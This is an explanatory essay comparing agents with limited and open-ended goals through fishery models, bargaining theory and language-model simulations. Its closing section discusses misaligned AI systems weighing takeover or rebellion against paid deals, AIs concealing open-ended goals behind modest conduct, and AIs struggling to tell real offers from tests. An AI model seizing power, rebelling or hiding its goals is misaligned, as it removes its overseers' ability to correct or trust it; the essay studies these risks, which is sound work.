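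The theorems cover only objectives for which more is always better. That includes the levelling curve, despite its ceiling, but not a capped target. If the content system gains no score from raising revenue and engagement beyond a combined total of 10, it can stop with all four attributes at 5, the best possible result. With a cap of 14, it can continue until diversity and well-being have each fallen to 1, which returns the total for all four attributes to its starting value of 16. If the cap is higher and the system can reach it, the designer ends up worse off than before the system ran. A cap therefore helps only if the designer sets it low enough, and the right level depends on the attributes that the objective leaves out. Even with a cap of 10, the system has no reason to protect diversity or well-being if something else threatens them.

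The model also assumes that every attribute competes with every other. That is plausible for a user's attention or a ton of steel, but some things people care about may hardly compete with the target. The robot then has no reason to use them up, though it might still damage them by accident.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. The first is for the robot to hold constant every attribute missing from its objective. Any improvement in a suitable objective is then a real improvement for the person, but it is hard to make a robot preserve a long list of things that nobody has written down. The second is for the person to keep changing the objective, each time choosing the attributes that matter most at the time. They prove that this works for a while if the robot wastes nothing and the person can update the objective before the robot has changed the world too much. The robot must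 also let the person update the objective.

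## What happens when such agents draw on a shared resource?

An agent that fishes a lake alone can leave some fish to breed and catch more later. If somebody else fishes the same lake, they catch part of what the agent leaves. This is called the commons problem. Each user gets the whole benefit of taking more now but bears only part of the later loss, so together they take more than is good for any of them. The problem can disappear when all the users have limited goals, but only if the resource regrows fast enough to meet all their needs and nobody starts hoarding.

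### The fish war

*The Great Fish War* (Levhari and Mirman, 1980) introduced the standard model, motivated by international conflicts over fishing rights. *Information Structure and the Tragedy of the Commons in Resource Extraction* (Amir and Nannerup, 2000) works out its solutions in full. Two players see the stock of fish each season and decide how much to catch. If they leave *s*, the next season's stock is s^α, where α is between 0 and 1. Stock is measured so that its unfished level is 1. Each player's utility is the logarithm of its own catch, so a 1% larger catch always adds the same utility and the goal is open-ended. Both players discount utility by a factor of β per season.

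A single owner of the lake would leave a share αβ of the stock each season. Leaving 1% more fish makes the next stock α% larger, and the owner weights that gain by β. Two players who cooperate do the same and split the catch. If they act separately, each treats the other's catch as lost and leaves a share αβ of the rest. If each catches a share λ of the stock, then

1 − 2λ = αβ(1 − λ), so the share left is αβ/(2 − αβ).

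With αβ = 0.5, two players each catch a quarter of the stock and leave half if they cooperate, but each catch a third and leave a third if they act separately.

Suppose the lake holds 100 tons when nobody fishes, β is 0.9 and α is 5/9. If the players cooperate, the stock settles at 42 tons at the start of each season, and each player catches 10.5 tons a season. If they compete, the stock settles at 25 tons, and each catches 8.4 tons. Competing players take a larger share of the stock, but the stock is so much smaller that each catches 20% less fish.

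More players leave less of the stock. With αβ = 0.5, the same calculation for *N* players gives a remaining share of 1/(N + 1), so ten players would leave one-eleventh of the stock.

In this model, racing never wipes out the fish, because a small stock regrows very quickly. Amir and Nannerup also consider a stock that grows by the same percentage every season. With β = 0.9, players who cooperate leave 90% of the stock each season, and players who race leave about 82%. If what remains grows by 15%, the stock rises by 3.5% a season under cooperation and shrinks by 6% under racing. At any growth rate between about 11% and 22%, the stock lasts if players cooperate and dies out if they race.

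The players race to catch fish because each bases its catch on the current stock. If one leaves an extra ton in the lake, the other sees the larger stock and catches a third of what that ton grows into. Amir and Nannerup show that the race ends if both players have to fix all their future catches in advance. Neither can then take advantage of the other's restraint, and their catches are exactly the cooperative ones, even though each still cares only about its own. Amir and Nannerup suggest that a regulator could require such commitments, but note that fixed schedules are much less attractive when regrowth is uncertain.

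Threats can also sustain cooperation. Amir and Nannerup describe an agreement in which both players fish at the cooperative rate until one breaks it, after which they race forever. In the 100-ton example, that threat is enough to keep both players at the cooperative catch. Cooperation becomes harder to sustain as the number of players grows. According to Hannesson's *Fishing as a Supergame* (1997), threats can support cooperation over highly mobile fish only among a fairly small number of agents, at reasonable discount rates.

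### Players who need only so much

Now suppose each player has a satiation point of 8 tons a season. Together they need 16 tons a season, and the lake in the example can replace at most about 21. If each catches its 8 tons, the stock falls from 100 tons and settles at about 74.

Neither player can gain by taking more, because each already has the highest utility it can get in every season. They therefore don't need an agreement, a threat or a regulator to hold back. They don't need patience either, since even a player that cared only about this season would have no use for a ninth ton. Their restraint is more robust than cooperation between open-ended players, which depends on how much they value the future.

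If the lake holds less than about 23 tons at the start of a season, taking 16 tons a season will exhaust it, even though neither player wants more than before. Players with modest needs can therefore exhaust a resource that others have already depleted.

The result also depends on the players' total need. If each player needs 12 tons, the total of 24 is more than the lake can replace. The race described earlier is then possible again, with a stock of 25 tons and catches of 8.4 tons each. The 12-ton limit doesn't restrain the players because both catch well below it. Adding a third player who needs 8 tons to the good case also brings the total to 24, so newcomers can make the race possible again even if no player's need grows.

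The two players can avoid a race even when their needs exceed the supply. Suppose one always takes its full 12 tons. Its catch doesn't rise when there are more fish, so the other player gets the whole benefit of any fish it leaves. The other's best plan is then to keep the stock at 42 tons and catch 9 tons a season, which is more than the 8.4 it would get in the race. Both players gain from this arrangement, but each would rather be the one that gets 12, and they might bargain or fight over the shares.

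### One open-ended player

The same reasoning applies if one player needs only 8 tons and the other always wants more. The second player can treat everything beyond the first player's 8 tons as its own. It fishes the stock down from 74 tons to 42, where it can catch 13 tons a season.

| Players | Stock at the start of a season (tons) | Catches (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| Two open-ended, cooperating | 42 | 10.5 and 10.5 |
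| Two open-ended, racing | 25 | 8.4 and 8.4 |
| Two that need 8 each | 74 | 8 and 8 |
| One that needs 8, one open-ended | 42 | 8 and 13 |
| Two that need 12 each, racing | 25 | 8.4 and 8.4 |
| Two that need 12 each, one giving way | 42 | 12 and 9 |

The open-ended player uses up the surplus in the lake, but the player with the limited goal still gets all it needs, because a single open-ended player has reason to look after the stock. Two open-ended players would race each other for the stock again, whatever the limits on everyone else.

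Even one open-ended player can ruin a resource that grows too slowly. Suppose the lake holds up to 100 tons of fish, the fish left after each season's catch grow by 5%, and two players each need 2 tons a season. They can take 4 tons a season forever, because the other 96 tons grow back to 100. Now suppose one of them instead values every ton equally, however many it has, with a discount factor of 0.9. A ton left in the lake becomes 1.05 tons next season, which is worth only 0.945 of a ton now to this player, so it catches everything it can at once. The other player has nothing to catch from the second season on.

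An open-ended agent's effect on its neighbours therefore depends partly on its patience. In the single-agent growth model, patience made such an agent expand further. Here, a patient agent has a reason to preserve the shared resource, but only for its own future catches.

### Reserves against a shortage

Players who need only a limited amount to eat can still take much more if they can store their catch. Suppose the two players in the 100-ton lake each need 8 tons a season, but each also wants to freeze five seasons' supply, or 40 tons, in case the fish run out. If they fill their freezers in one season while eating 8 tons each, they take 96 tons. The remaining 4 tons grow back to about 17, barely enough to feed both players for one more season.

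The two players could fill the same freezers without endangering the lake. The lake can replace about 21 tons of fish a season, which leaves 5 tons to store after both have eaten. At that rate, they could fill both freezers in about 16 seasons. They could also empty the lake and then live on frozen fish until it recovered. Either plan requires each player to trust the other. If one expects the other to fill its freezer at once, it should fill its own first, because the lake will be empty if it waits. A false rumour that one player is hoarding could therefore cause the shortage both feared.

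Doubt can make a player want to store still more, just as it kept the paperclip maker recounting. If nothing penalizes storage, a player that wants to be as sure as possible of its 8 tons will always want to take and store more from the lake, even though it needs only a limited amount of food.

A shared reserve doesn't set off this race as long as the players trust the rules for using it, because it gives each of them security without a private stockpile that the other would fear.

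### Wanting more than a rival

Some goals have a limit but still can't be met for everyone, however large the supply. Suppose each player wants to catch at least one ton more than the other. The goal has a definite finish and gives a player no use for a second ton of advantage. But if the catches are *a* and *b*, both players are satisfied only if

a ≥ b + 1 and b ≥ a + 1.

Adding the two conditions gives 0 ≥ 2, so no pair of catches can satisfy both. If both players catch 8 tons, each has reason to catch 9, and if one does, the other has reason to catch 10. A bigger lake only lets them keep raising their catches for longer. Setting the goal as a share of the total doesn't help if each player wants more than half, because the two shares always add up to 100%.

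A player who wants to be one ton ahead can also reach that goal by destroying a ton of its rival's fish, which might be easier than catching another ton. Relative goals can therefore lead to sabotage even when fish are plentiful, whereas a player who only needs 8 tons gains nothing by cutting the rival's nets unless fish are scarce.

The conflict disappears if each player wants only *at least as much* as the other, because any equal division then satisfies both. Similarly, all five members of a group can have at least the average, but they can't all have more than the average. A designer who gives agents a target should therefore check whether it refers to other agents' results. "Sell 1,000 units" and "outsell the competition" both have an end point, but only the first can be met by every seller if demand is large enough.

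### Games in which players need only enough

Game theorists usually assume that players maximise. But a phone with a clear enough signal gains little from a clearer one, so engineers who design wireless networks have developed *satisfaction games*, in which each player has a condition to meet. *Bayesian Rationality in Satisfaction Games* (White, Rynkiewicz and colleagues, 2023) reviews the research on these games.

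A game of this kind specifies which actions would satisfy each player, given the other players' actions. A *satisfaction equilibrium* is a combination of actions that satisfies everyone. For example, two boats that each need 8 tons of fish are in a satisfaction equilibrium when each catches 8 tons from a lake that can supply both. In a *generalised* satisfaction equilibrium, some players may be unsatisfied, but none of them could become satisfied by changing only its own action. If each player gets a utility of 1 when satisfied and 0 otherwise, the generalised satisfaction equilibria are exactly the Nash equilibria in which no player chooses actions at random.

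Even the weaker kind of equilibrium may not exist. For example, two boats can each fish in either of two bays, but one wants to share a bay and the other wants to fish alone. Whichever bays they choose, one boat is unsatisfied and can fix this by moving, so they never settle, even though neither wants much. White and colleagues also report that finding an equilibrium is in general NP-hard, so no known method is fast for all large games. Agents with modest goals can therefore still be hard to coordinate, although finding an equilibrium may take less effort than it would with maximisers.

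In the simplest search method, satisfied players repeat their last action and unsatisfied players try actions at random. This method can fail if a player has a *clipping action*, which satisfies that player whatever the others do. Suppose a boat needs at least 8 tons of fish and happens to catch 50. It is satisfied, so it repeats the 50-ton catch every season, even if this leaves too little for the others. The search then stalls although a better arrangement exists.

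The boat needs only 8 tons to meet its goal, but the goal gives it no reason to stop there. Satisficing has this weakness in other settings too. The fish-war players with a satiation point are also indifferent to a ninth ton, unless taking it endangers their own future catches. White and colleagues mention work on "efficient" equilibria, in which each action has a cost and a player can prefer the least costly action that satisfies it. If catching fish takes fuel, the boat has a reason to stop at 8 tons.

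White and colleagues propose letting satisfied players keep changing their actions. In their method, each player compares how often it was satisfied with how often another action would have satisfied it, and shifts towards actions that would have satisfied it more often. In their wireless examples, this almost always reached an equilibrium, while the simpler method sometimes didn't. It needs more information than the simpler method because each player has to know what the others did. They also test a version in which a player learns only from whether its own past actions satisfied it.

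Dividing a fixed supply is easier than managing a stock that regrows. In *Fair Allocation Without Trade*, Gutman and Nisan (2012) consider computer jobs that each need resources in fixed proportions, such as 1,000 processors with one terabyte of memory. Extra processors are useless to a job without the memory to go with them. An allocation is therefore efficient if no job holds resources it can't use and no useful resources stay idle. The jobs don't need to trade or use money. But many allocations meet these conditions, including some that give one job everything it can use and another very little, so efficiency alone doesn't determine who should get less when there isn't enough for every job.

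### Language models at the lake

These models assume that players understand the lake and choose well. Experiments with language models show what happens when that assumption is doubtful. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes GovSim, a simulation in which five copies of the same model fish a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month they privately choose their catches, learn what everyone took, and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons, so the group can take 50 tons a month from a full lake indefinitely, or 10 tons each. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the lake collapses. A run counts as a survival if the lake lasts twelve months.

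Piatti and colleagues tested fifteen models on three similar problems: a shared fishery, a shared pasture and a polluted river. The instructions give every agent an open-ended goal. A fisherman, for example, earns a thousand dollars a ton and wants to "optimize his income in the long run over many months." GPT-4o did best, surviving in 53.3% of runs across the three problems, followed by Claude 3 Opus at 46.7% and GPT-4-turbo at 40%. Most of the others never survived, and many emptied the resource in the first month. GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo survived all five runs of the fishery, which was the easiest problem.

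The collapses resemble the fish war but seem to have a different cause. In theory, players race because they correctly foresee what their rivals will do. In GovSim, the models that failed were mostly bad at working out the effects of their own catches. When Piatti and colleagues tested them separately on choosing a sustainable catch, the models' scores predicted how long their groups lasted. The researchers also added one sentence to the agents' memory, stating how much each could take before the stock would shrink. Groups then lasted four months longer on average, though the agents' goal and income stayed the same. The sentence may also have worked as a hint about how to behave, so the result isn't perfect evidence that the agents had been miscalculating.

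GPT-4o's results show why restraint alone isn't evidence of a limited goal. In the fishery, its agents each caught about 6 tons a month, although they could have taken 10 and were instructed to seek income. Once the added sentence gave them the safe limit, they caught nearly 10. Apparently they had been fishing cautiously because they didn't know the limit.

Piatti and colleagues also tested how one greedy member affects a group. Four agents, told to care about their village, fished for three months before a fifth arrived who only wanted to make money and didn't care whether any fish remained. With GPT-4o, survival across the three problems fell from 53.3% to 33.3%. The fishery survived in every run, but the pasture and the river always collapsed. In one successful run, the newcomer began with large catches and reduced them after the others talked to it. The newcomer's greed was not the only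 change, since it also knew nothing of the group's earlier discussions and the original members had new instructions. The result still fits the theory in one respect, because the newcomer's disregard for the future, and not just its wish for more, should endanger a regrowing stock.

*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes the agents' individual goals as maximising their consumption and surviving. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) uses a newer version of the lake with a definite threshold for survival. Rehm tested eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, in groups of five. Each agent needs 7 tons a round, or 35 for the group. An agent that falls short must draw on its savings, and if these run out, it leaves the game for good.

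Rehm varied how much the lake could supply. In some groups, the agents could also propose laws, written as short computer programs, and vote on them. The figures below are the share of runs that lasted all twelve rounds without anyone starving.

| Lake's eventual capacity (tons) | Sustainable catch per round | Group's need | Survival without laws | Survival with laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 35 | 52.5% | 75% |
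| 65 | 32.5 | 35 | 5% | 5% |
| 56 | 28 | 35 | 0% | 2.5% |

As in the capped fish war, the outcome depends heavily on whether regrowth covers total needs. But nearly half the groups without laws failed even when it did. The rules make 7 tons the minimum for survival, not a point beyond which more fish are useless. The improvement from laws in the richest lake is uncertain, because it loses statistical significance once Rehm corrects for six comparisons.

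One model nevertheless behaved as if the minimum were a limit. In the richest lake, GPT-5.4 Mini's groups survived all five runs without laws and took exactly 70% of the sustainable catch, divided equally at 7 tons per agent per round. When the capacity fell to 65 tons, the same model's groups lost the lake in every run. With the same rules and the same need, Claude Haiku 4.5's groups emptied even the richest lake after fewer than three rounds on average. With only five runs per model, these results can't show what either model was aiming at, but they show that the same threshold can lead to very different catches.

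In the 2024 GovSim experiment, the models that never kept a resource going took more than the *whole group's* sustainable catch in about 20% to 40% of individual harvests. Rehm found this in at most about 1% of harvests. Rehm's groups failed because catches that looked moderate individually added up to too much.

In the poorest lake, Rehm gave some groups a shared treasury of 100 units, which they could distribute only by passing a law. Survival rose from 2.5% to 27.5%, and all five agents remained in ten of the eleven successful runs. Letting the models reason longer raised survival by the same amount, but every successful group had removed members to reduce its needs. Without either change, agents often proposed such removals but almost always voted them down. Across all three lakes, only 1.6% of removal laws passed when the ballot named the members to be removed.

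Neither experiment makes the main comparison, which would put agents that want a fixed catch in the same lake as agents that want as much as they can get. GovSim's agents want as much income as possible, and Rehm's have a minimum but no maximum. The BioBlue tests do give language models a level to maintain, but each model acts alone. Changing the instructions might make a large difference. When Rehm asked agents in the poorest lake to vote on their own removal, 34% agreed. That rose to 91% with one added sentence about duty to the community and fell to 2.5% with one about self-interest.

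## Which agents would rather bargain than fight?

Agents that need the same resources can divide them by agreement or fight over them. Suppose an agent has a 0.8 probability of winning a fight that would destroy a tenth of the resources, leaving the winner with 90% and the loser with nothing. If the agent values resources in proportion to their amount, fighting is worth as much to it as a guaranteed 0.8 × 90% = 72% of the resources, so it rejects any smaller share.

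For an agent that needs only 1% and has no use for more, having enough is worth 1 and not having enough is worth 0. A fight is then worth 0.8, because it gives the agent an 80% chance of ending up with far more than it needs. A deal for 1% is worth the probability that the other side honours it, so the agent accepts if that probability is above 80%.

### Shares and promises

The other side wins only one fight in five, and fighting costs it 2% of the stakes. A fight is therefore worth 18% to it, and it would give up as much as 82% to avoid one. Even an agent with the plain count can therefore make a deal, for any share between 72% and 82%. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, proves that such a range exists whenever war is costly, given three conditions. Both sides must recognise that there is one true probability of victory, even if their estimates of it differ. Neither side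 can prefer a gamble to getting its average result for certain, and the sides must be able to divide the stakes as finely as they like. If one side wins with probability *p*, and war costs it *a* and the other side *b*, the range for its share runs from *p* − *a* to *p* + *b*. Here *p* is 80%, *a* is 8% and *b* is 2%.

Distrust changes the share an agent would accept in a bargain. The table shows the smallest share each agent would accept if a broken promise would leave it with nothing. The agent with the levelling curve gets a utility of x/(x + 1%) from a share of *x*.

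| Chance that the other side keeps its word | Plain count | Levelling curve | Needs only 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 72% | 3.8% | 1% |
| 90% | 80% | 7.3% | 1% |
| 85% | 85% | 13% | 1% |
| 75% | 96% | No share is enough | No share is enough |

An agent with the plain count wants a larger share to make up for the risk of betrayal. Since the other side won't give more than 82%, there is no deal if trust falls below about 88%. The agent that needs 1% asks for the same share whether trust is 100% or 85%. But if trust falls below 80%, offering it ten or fifty times as much doesn't help, because it has no use for the extra. Negotiations with this agent are therefore almost entirely about whether the other side will keep its word.

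The agent that needs 1% is also indifferent to the destruction a fight would cause, since the remaining nine-tenths is still far more than it needs. If it is strong enough to win with a probability of 99%, it accepts a deal only if it is more than 99% sure that the other side will keep it. An equally strong agent with the plain count would need to be only about 90% sure, provided the other side offered nearly everything. So an agent with a limited goal will accept a smaller share, but if it is very strong, it may need more assurance that the other side will keep the deal.

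The agent needs less trust in the other side if it could still fight after a betrayal. If its chance of winning would still be 80%, it loses nothing by trying the deal first. If the delay would cut that chance to 40%, it needs to be only about 67% confident that the other side will keep its word.

### Why promises fail

Fearon calls it a commitment problem when two sides both prefer some deal to war, but one of them would later have reason to break it and no authority can stop it. A shift in power can create this problem. Suppose an agent with the plain count has a 20% chance of winning today but will have an 80% chance next year. The other side can expect 72% if it fights now. If it waits, the agent will be able to demand up to 82%, leaving the other side with as little as 18%. The agent can promise to demand less next year, but it will have no reason to keep that promise. If most of the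 value lies in later years, the other side does better to attack at once. According to Fearon, a declining state in this situation fears the peace it will have to accept later more than it fears a later attack.

If the rising agent needs only 1%, the other side keeps 99% in that later peace, so it has no reason to attack now. Limited goals have this advantage only if the other side knows about the limit. Until it is strong enough to take more, an agent with an open-ended goal has every reason to claim that it needs only 1%.

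The problem returns if the agent with the limited goal is the one losing power. Suppose it has an 80% chance of winning today and no chance next year. The other side can promise the agent 1% a year, but next year it could keep that 1% for itself. If the agent expects this, it has reason to fight while it can still win. The other side would lose little by keeping its promise, but if nobody can enforce the promise, even a small loss can be reason enough to break it.

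Surprise attacks create another commitment problem. Fearon compares the two sides to gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than risk a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. If whoever strikes first has an 80% chance of winning, a first strike is worth 72% to each of two agents that use the plain count, and no division gives both that much. If one needs only 1%, the other can keep 99% by staying at peace. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to states, and concludes that commitment problems in particular add to the risk of a pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence.

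Fearon's other main explanation is that each side has private information about its strength and reason to misrepresent it. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his own side's chances at fifty-fifty. Japan couldn't correct the Russians by announcing how good its army was, because they had no reason to believe it. Japan also might have ruined its plans by revealing them.

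Such disagreements matter less when one side needs little. Suppose an agent thinks it has a 90% chance of winning, and the other side puts the agent's chance at 30%. With the plain count, the agent demands at least 81%, but the other side will give at most 37%, so they fight. If the agent needs only 1%, they can agree on the share, but the agent will still take the deal only if it is more than 90% sure that the other side will keep it.

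### Gambling to reach a target

A limited goal makes an agent cautious only if the agent can reach its limit safely. Suppose a gambler has 50 coins and needs 100, and anything less is useless to her. She can make even-money bets, each with a 47% chance of winning. If she stakes everything at once, she succeeds 47% of the time. If she bets one coin at a time until she reaches 100 or runs out, her chance is

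1/(1 + (0.53/0.47)⁵⁰) ≈ 0.0025, or about 0.25%.

She loses 6% of whatever she stakes, on average, so the single 50-coin bet loses an average of three coins. The one-coin bets go on for about 830 rounds on average, and by then she has usually lost everything. Staking as much as the target requires is called bold play, and it is the right policy here only because the odds are against her. If she won 53% of the bets, betting one coin at a time would succeed 99.75% of the time.

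Someone who valued every coin equally would refuse to bet, since betting boldly turns 50 coins into 47 on average. The gambler bets boldly because, as with the dated order, falling just short of her target is worth nothing to her.

The same scoring can lead an agent to start a fight it will probably lose. Suppose an agent needs 60% of everything, counts any smaller share as failure, and has only a 5% chance of winning. The other side will offer at most 14.5%, which is useless to the agent, so it fights for its 5% chance. An agent with the plain count would have accepted 4.5%. (If the target were 95%, fighting would be pointless too, because the winner keeps only 90%.)

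Fearon's proof does not cover such an agent, because it prefers a gamble to a guaranteed share equal to the gamble's average payoff. He compares such a leader to a compulsive gambler and doubts that many have existed, because leaders normally want to keep the territory and power they have. Hitler may be an exception. A designer could easily give a machine this preference by accident, by giving it no credit for a large order unless it completes the whole order.

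A lottery could still prevent the fight. If the agent has a one in ten chance of getting 60%, and otherwise gets nothing, its chance of success doubles. The other side keeps 94% on average, compared with 85.5% if they fight. Fearon mentions that Mafia families apparently avoided wars by allocating construction contracts by lottery. But an agent that loses the draw still has a 5% chance of success in a fight, and nothing to lose by starting one. Powell (2006) argues that the trouble with stakes that can't be divided is really a commitment problem, not a separate cause of war.

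### Long shots

An agent whose utility has no upper limit may gamble even when it already has a great deal. Suppose an agent with the plain count has a million clips and can repeatedly bet them all, with a 51% chance of doubling them and a 49% chance of losing them. Each bet raises the expected number of clips by 2%, so the agent accepts every time. After ten bets, its expected total is 1.22 million clips, but it has only about a 0.1% chance of having any. After a hundred bets, that chance is about 6 in 10³⁰. An agent with the levelling curve would refuse the first bet.

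The St Petersburg game leads to a similar result with a single gamble. The prize is 2 clips with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each of the infinitely many possible prizes adds one clip to the expected total, so that total is infinite. An agent with the plain count would therefore give up any finite number of clips to play once. If clips beyond the thousandth add nothing, playing is worth about 11 clips, and raising that cap to a million increases this only to about 21.

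The game is a problem for the theory of unlimited utility as well as for the gambler. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, point out that a player would trade whatever she wins for another play. The game is therefore better than every one of its possible results.

In bargaining, an agent with unlimited utility can be swayed by enormous promises. Yudkowsky called the problem Pascal's mugging, and Bostrom turned it into a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him generously the next day. Pascal doubts it, so the mugger raises the offer. If Pascal gives him a one in 1,000 chance of keeping his word, a promise of 2,000 times the wallet's value makes the trade look good. If Pascal thinks the chance is smaller, the mugger can make up for it by promising more.

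Pascal could reply that a larger promise is less believable. If he always thinks the chance of getting *N* times his money back is less than 1/*N*, no promise will persuade him. But his estimate of that chance then has to keep falling fast enough as the promise grows, however much the mugger offers. With bounded utility he doesn't need this defence. For example, if nothing could be worth more to him than a thousand wallets, he can refuse any promise that he thinks has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of coming true.

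Beckstead and Thomas show that a ceiling has drawbacks of its own. In their example, a devil offers someone with one year left to live a 0.999 probability of ten years in exchange for that certain year. The devil then offers a hundred years at 0.999², and so on. Every trade multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by only 0.1%, so each seems worth taking. After 50,000 trades, the person will almost certainly die that night, with less than one chance in 10²¹ of living 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years.

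Any theory of such choices must have at least one of three unattractive features. It can be *reckless*, giving up any certain good for a tiny chance of a sufficiently large one. It can be *timid*, sometimes refusing a prize, however large, to avoid a tiny increase in risk. Or it can allow A to be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C. An agent that maximises expected value is reckless if value has no upper limit and timid if it has one.

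Timidity can lead to strange choices even at ordinary odds. Suppose ten billion years of happy life are close to the ceiling. An agent expecting that life may refuse a coin flip that would give it 10⁸⁰ happy years instead on heads and add one second of misery on tails. The ceiling can also make an agent's choices depend on things it can't affect. If many good lives already exist in distant galaxies, the world may be so close to the ceiling that helping people nearby adds very little value.

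An agent with bounded utility may still bet on unlikely possibilities. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians can't quite rule out that their records conceal a terrible past. If the records are true, the agent's utility is already near its upper bound and more good adds almost nothing, but if they are false, a small benefit adds much more. The agent may therefore prefer helping a few people in the unlikely case that the records are false to helping everyone in the likely case that they are true. The paperclip maker that keeps recounting does much the same thing, since it can gain only in the unlikely case that it has miscounted.

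Beckstead and Thomas find none of the three options comfortable. A timid agent may turn down an excellent offer, but recklessness seems worse for someone who has to bargain with the agent, because a reckless agent may break an agreement for a chance that nobody else would take seriously.

### Who makes the better partner?

People who favour limited goals argue that such goals make an agent's conduct easier to predict. An agent that maintains a supply of water might betray its partner if the partner blocks its access to water or if the supply runs short, and the partner can watch for both. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible might cooperate for decades and then turn on its partner because it calculates that this would produce 0.01% more clips in the distant future. To foresee this, the partner would need to understand the agent's whole plan.

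A fixed need also becomes easier to meet as resources grow. If the total increases a hundredfold, an agent that needed 1% of the old total needs only 0.01% of the new one, while the agent with the plain count still demands 72%.

But predictability can make an agent easy to exploit. Someone who controls its water supply, or its water gauge, can control much of what it does. Anyone can also win its help with a small offer. If 1% is enough to keep the agent at peace, an enemy may be able to turn it against its partner by offering the same amount, unless the agent already has what it needs.

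Predictions also depend on knowing which kind of agent is involved. An open-ended agent can imitate a limited one while giving up little, because the two may behave alike until a rare opportunity to seize much more arises. A long record of modest conduct is therefore weak evidence that an agent's goals are limited, particularly if the agent was never in a position to win.

The timing of payment is a further difficulty in bargaining with a limited agent. Suppose the agent agrees to work for a month if the other side completes its order of a million clips. If the other side pays first, the agent has nothing more to gain by working, but if the agent works first, it has to trust the other side to pay. An open-ended agent always wants another payment, so the chance of future business can give it a reason to keep its word. Paying a limited agent in instalments helps, but the last instalment raises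 the same problem. An agent with a maintenance goal needs a new payment every year, which partly avoids the problem, but both sides then have to keep trusting each other indefinitely.

An agent with limited goals is a better bargaining partner mainly when its needs are small, known to others and not yet met, and when it has good reason to expect that it will receive what it bargained for.

### Deals with AI systems

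Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, applies this reasoning to misaligned AI systems, whose goals conflict with those of the people who built them. Shulman argues that an AI has less motive to try to defeat humanity if it is unsure of succeeding. Its choice depends on how the expected utility of cooperating compares with the utilities of successful and failed aggression. If people can't make AI systems robustly safe, Shulman suggests building ones whose demands for resources are easy to satisfy, and making credible commitments that narrow the gap between what they would get from cooperating and what they would get from winning.

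Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill develop a similar proposal in Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026). They argue that if an AI's utility rises in proportion to its resources and it has a 50% chance of taking over, people would have to offer it more than half the universe to keep it from rebelling. The AI might not believe such an offer, and rebellion would then remain its best option. They therefore want developers to train AI systems to value extra resources less the more they have. In their example, the AI prefers $40 for certain to an even chance of $100 or nothing. Such an AI needn't have a satiation point, as the levelling curve in the table shows.

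The benefit depends on how strong the AI is. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025), by Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris, considers early misaligned systems with no more than about a 1% chance of success. It argues that such an AI doesn't necessarily need diminishing returns to resources, and that it matters more that the AI doesn't want people to do things they find abhorrent. The earlier arithmetic supports this. With a 1% chance of winning a fight that destroys a tenth of everything, even an agent with the plain count would accept 0.9% of everything, if it trusted the offer.

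Even 0.9% of the universe's resources would be an enormous amount to promise an AI. A comment on *Making deals with early schemers* argues that an AI with bounded utility would accept a deal for a very small fraction of all future resources, and that failing to make credible offers would waste a great deal of value. The comment also suggests weakening the AI's alternatives to a deal by varying the training data between generations, which would give a misaligned AI less reason to expect that its successors will share its goals and win on its behalf.

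At the other extreme, Forethought accepts that payment won't restrain an AI that is nearly certain to win. Limited goals therefore help most with systems in between, which are strong enough that an agent with open-ended goals would be expensive to pay off, but not so strong that one with limited goals would ignore a good offer.

Even a deal that takes few resources to honor needs a believable promise, and an AI is badly placed to judge one. According to Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, people have so much control over an AI's situation that it may find it hard to tell a real offer from a test. Its developers can write its inputs and change what it remembers. It also can't normally sue them. Once it has revealed its goals or given up a chance to escape, it may have nothing left to bargain with, which would put it in the position of the declining power in Fearon's model.

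*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* agrees that credibility is a bottleneck but considers it easier to overcome than earlier writers did. It recommends prioritizing deals that both sides can complete and verify soon over long-term promises. Such deals are better suited to an AI with a small, completable goal, which one payment can satisfy, than to an AI with a maintenance goal, which has to depend on people for as long as the goal lasts.

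The people making the offer also need a fairly accurate picture of what the AI wants. An offer of 1% is useless if the AI needs 2%, and an AI with an all-or-nothing target might fight over the difference. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* notes that dealmaking requires one party to want something and the other to know it, which makes it hard to discuss without treating AI systems like people. The calculations here, though, don't require an AI to have feelings.

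Thornley and MacAskill hope that AI systems would, in return for payment, reveal their misalignment and do the safety research needed to align their more powerful successors (*Risk-Averse AIs*). But one reader objected to Forethought that cautious systems would give no warning, because they would rebel only when nobody could stop them. A commenter on *Risk-Averse AIs* suggests that people may even want AI systems to be risk-seeking, because a takeover attempt with almost no chance of success would expose the danger. The commenter thinks such an attempt would be much clearer evidence than a confession obtained in a deal.

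A reply under *Risk-Averse AIs* argues that people could buy so much from risk-averse systems that this would reduce future risk more than catching a rebel would, without the danger that the rebel succeeds. The disagreement depends partly on how convincing a paid confession would be. An AI paid to admit that it is misaligned has reason to say so whether or not it is true, so developers would need some way to check. A failed takeover attempt needs less checking, but its safety depends on whether people judged the AI's chances correctly.

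## Does competition favour agents with open-ended goals?

Two agents that divide their resources fairly today can still end up very unequal if one grows faster. Suppose two investment funds start at the same size, and one grows by 4% a year and the other by 5%. The slower fund holds 28% of the total after a century and less than 1% after 500 years. If the slower fund didn't grow at all, its share would fall below 1% within a century.

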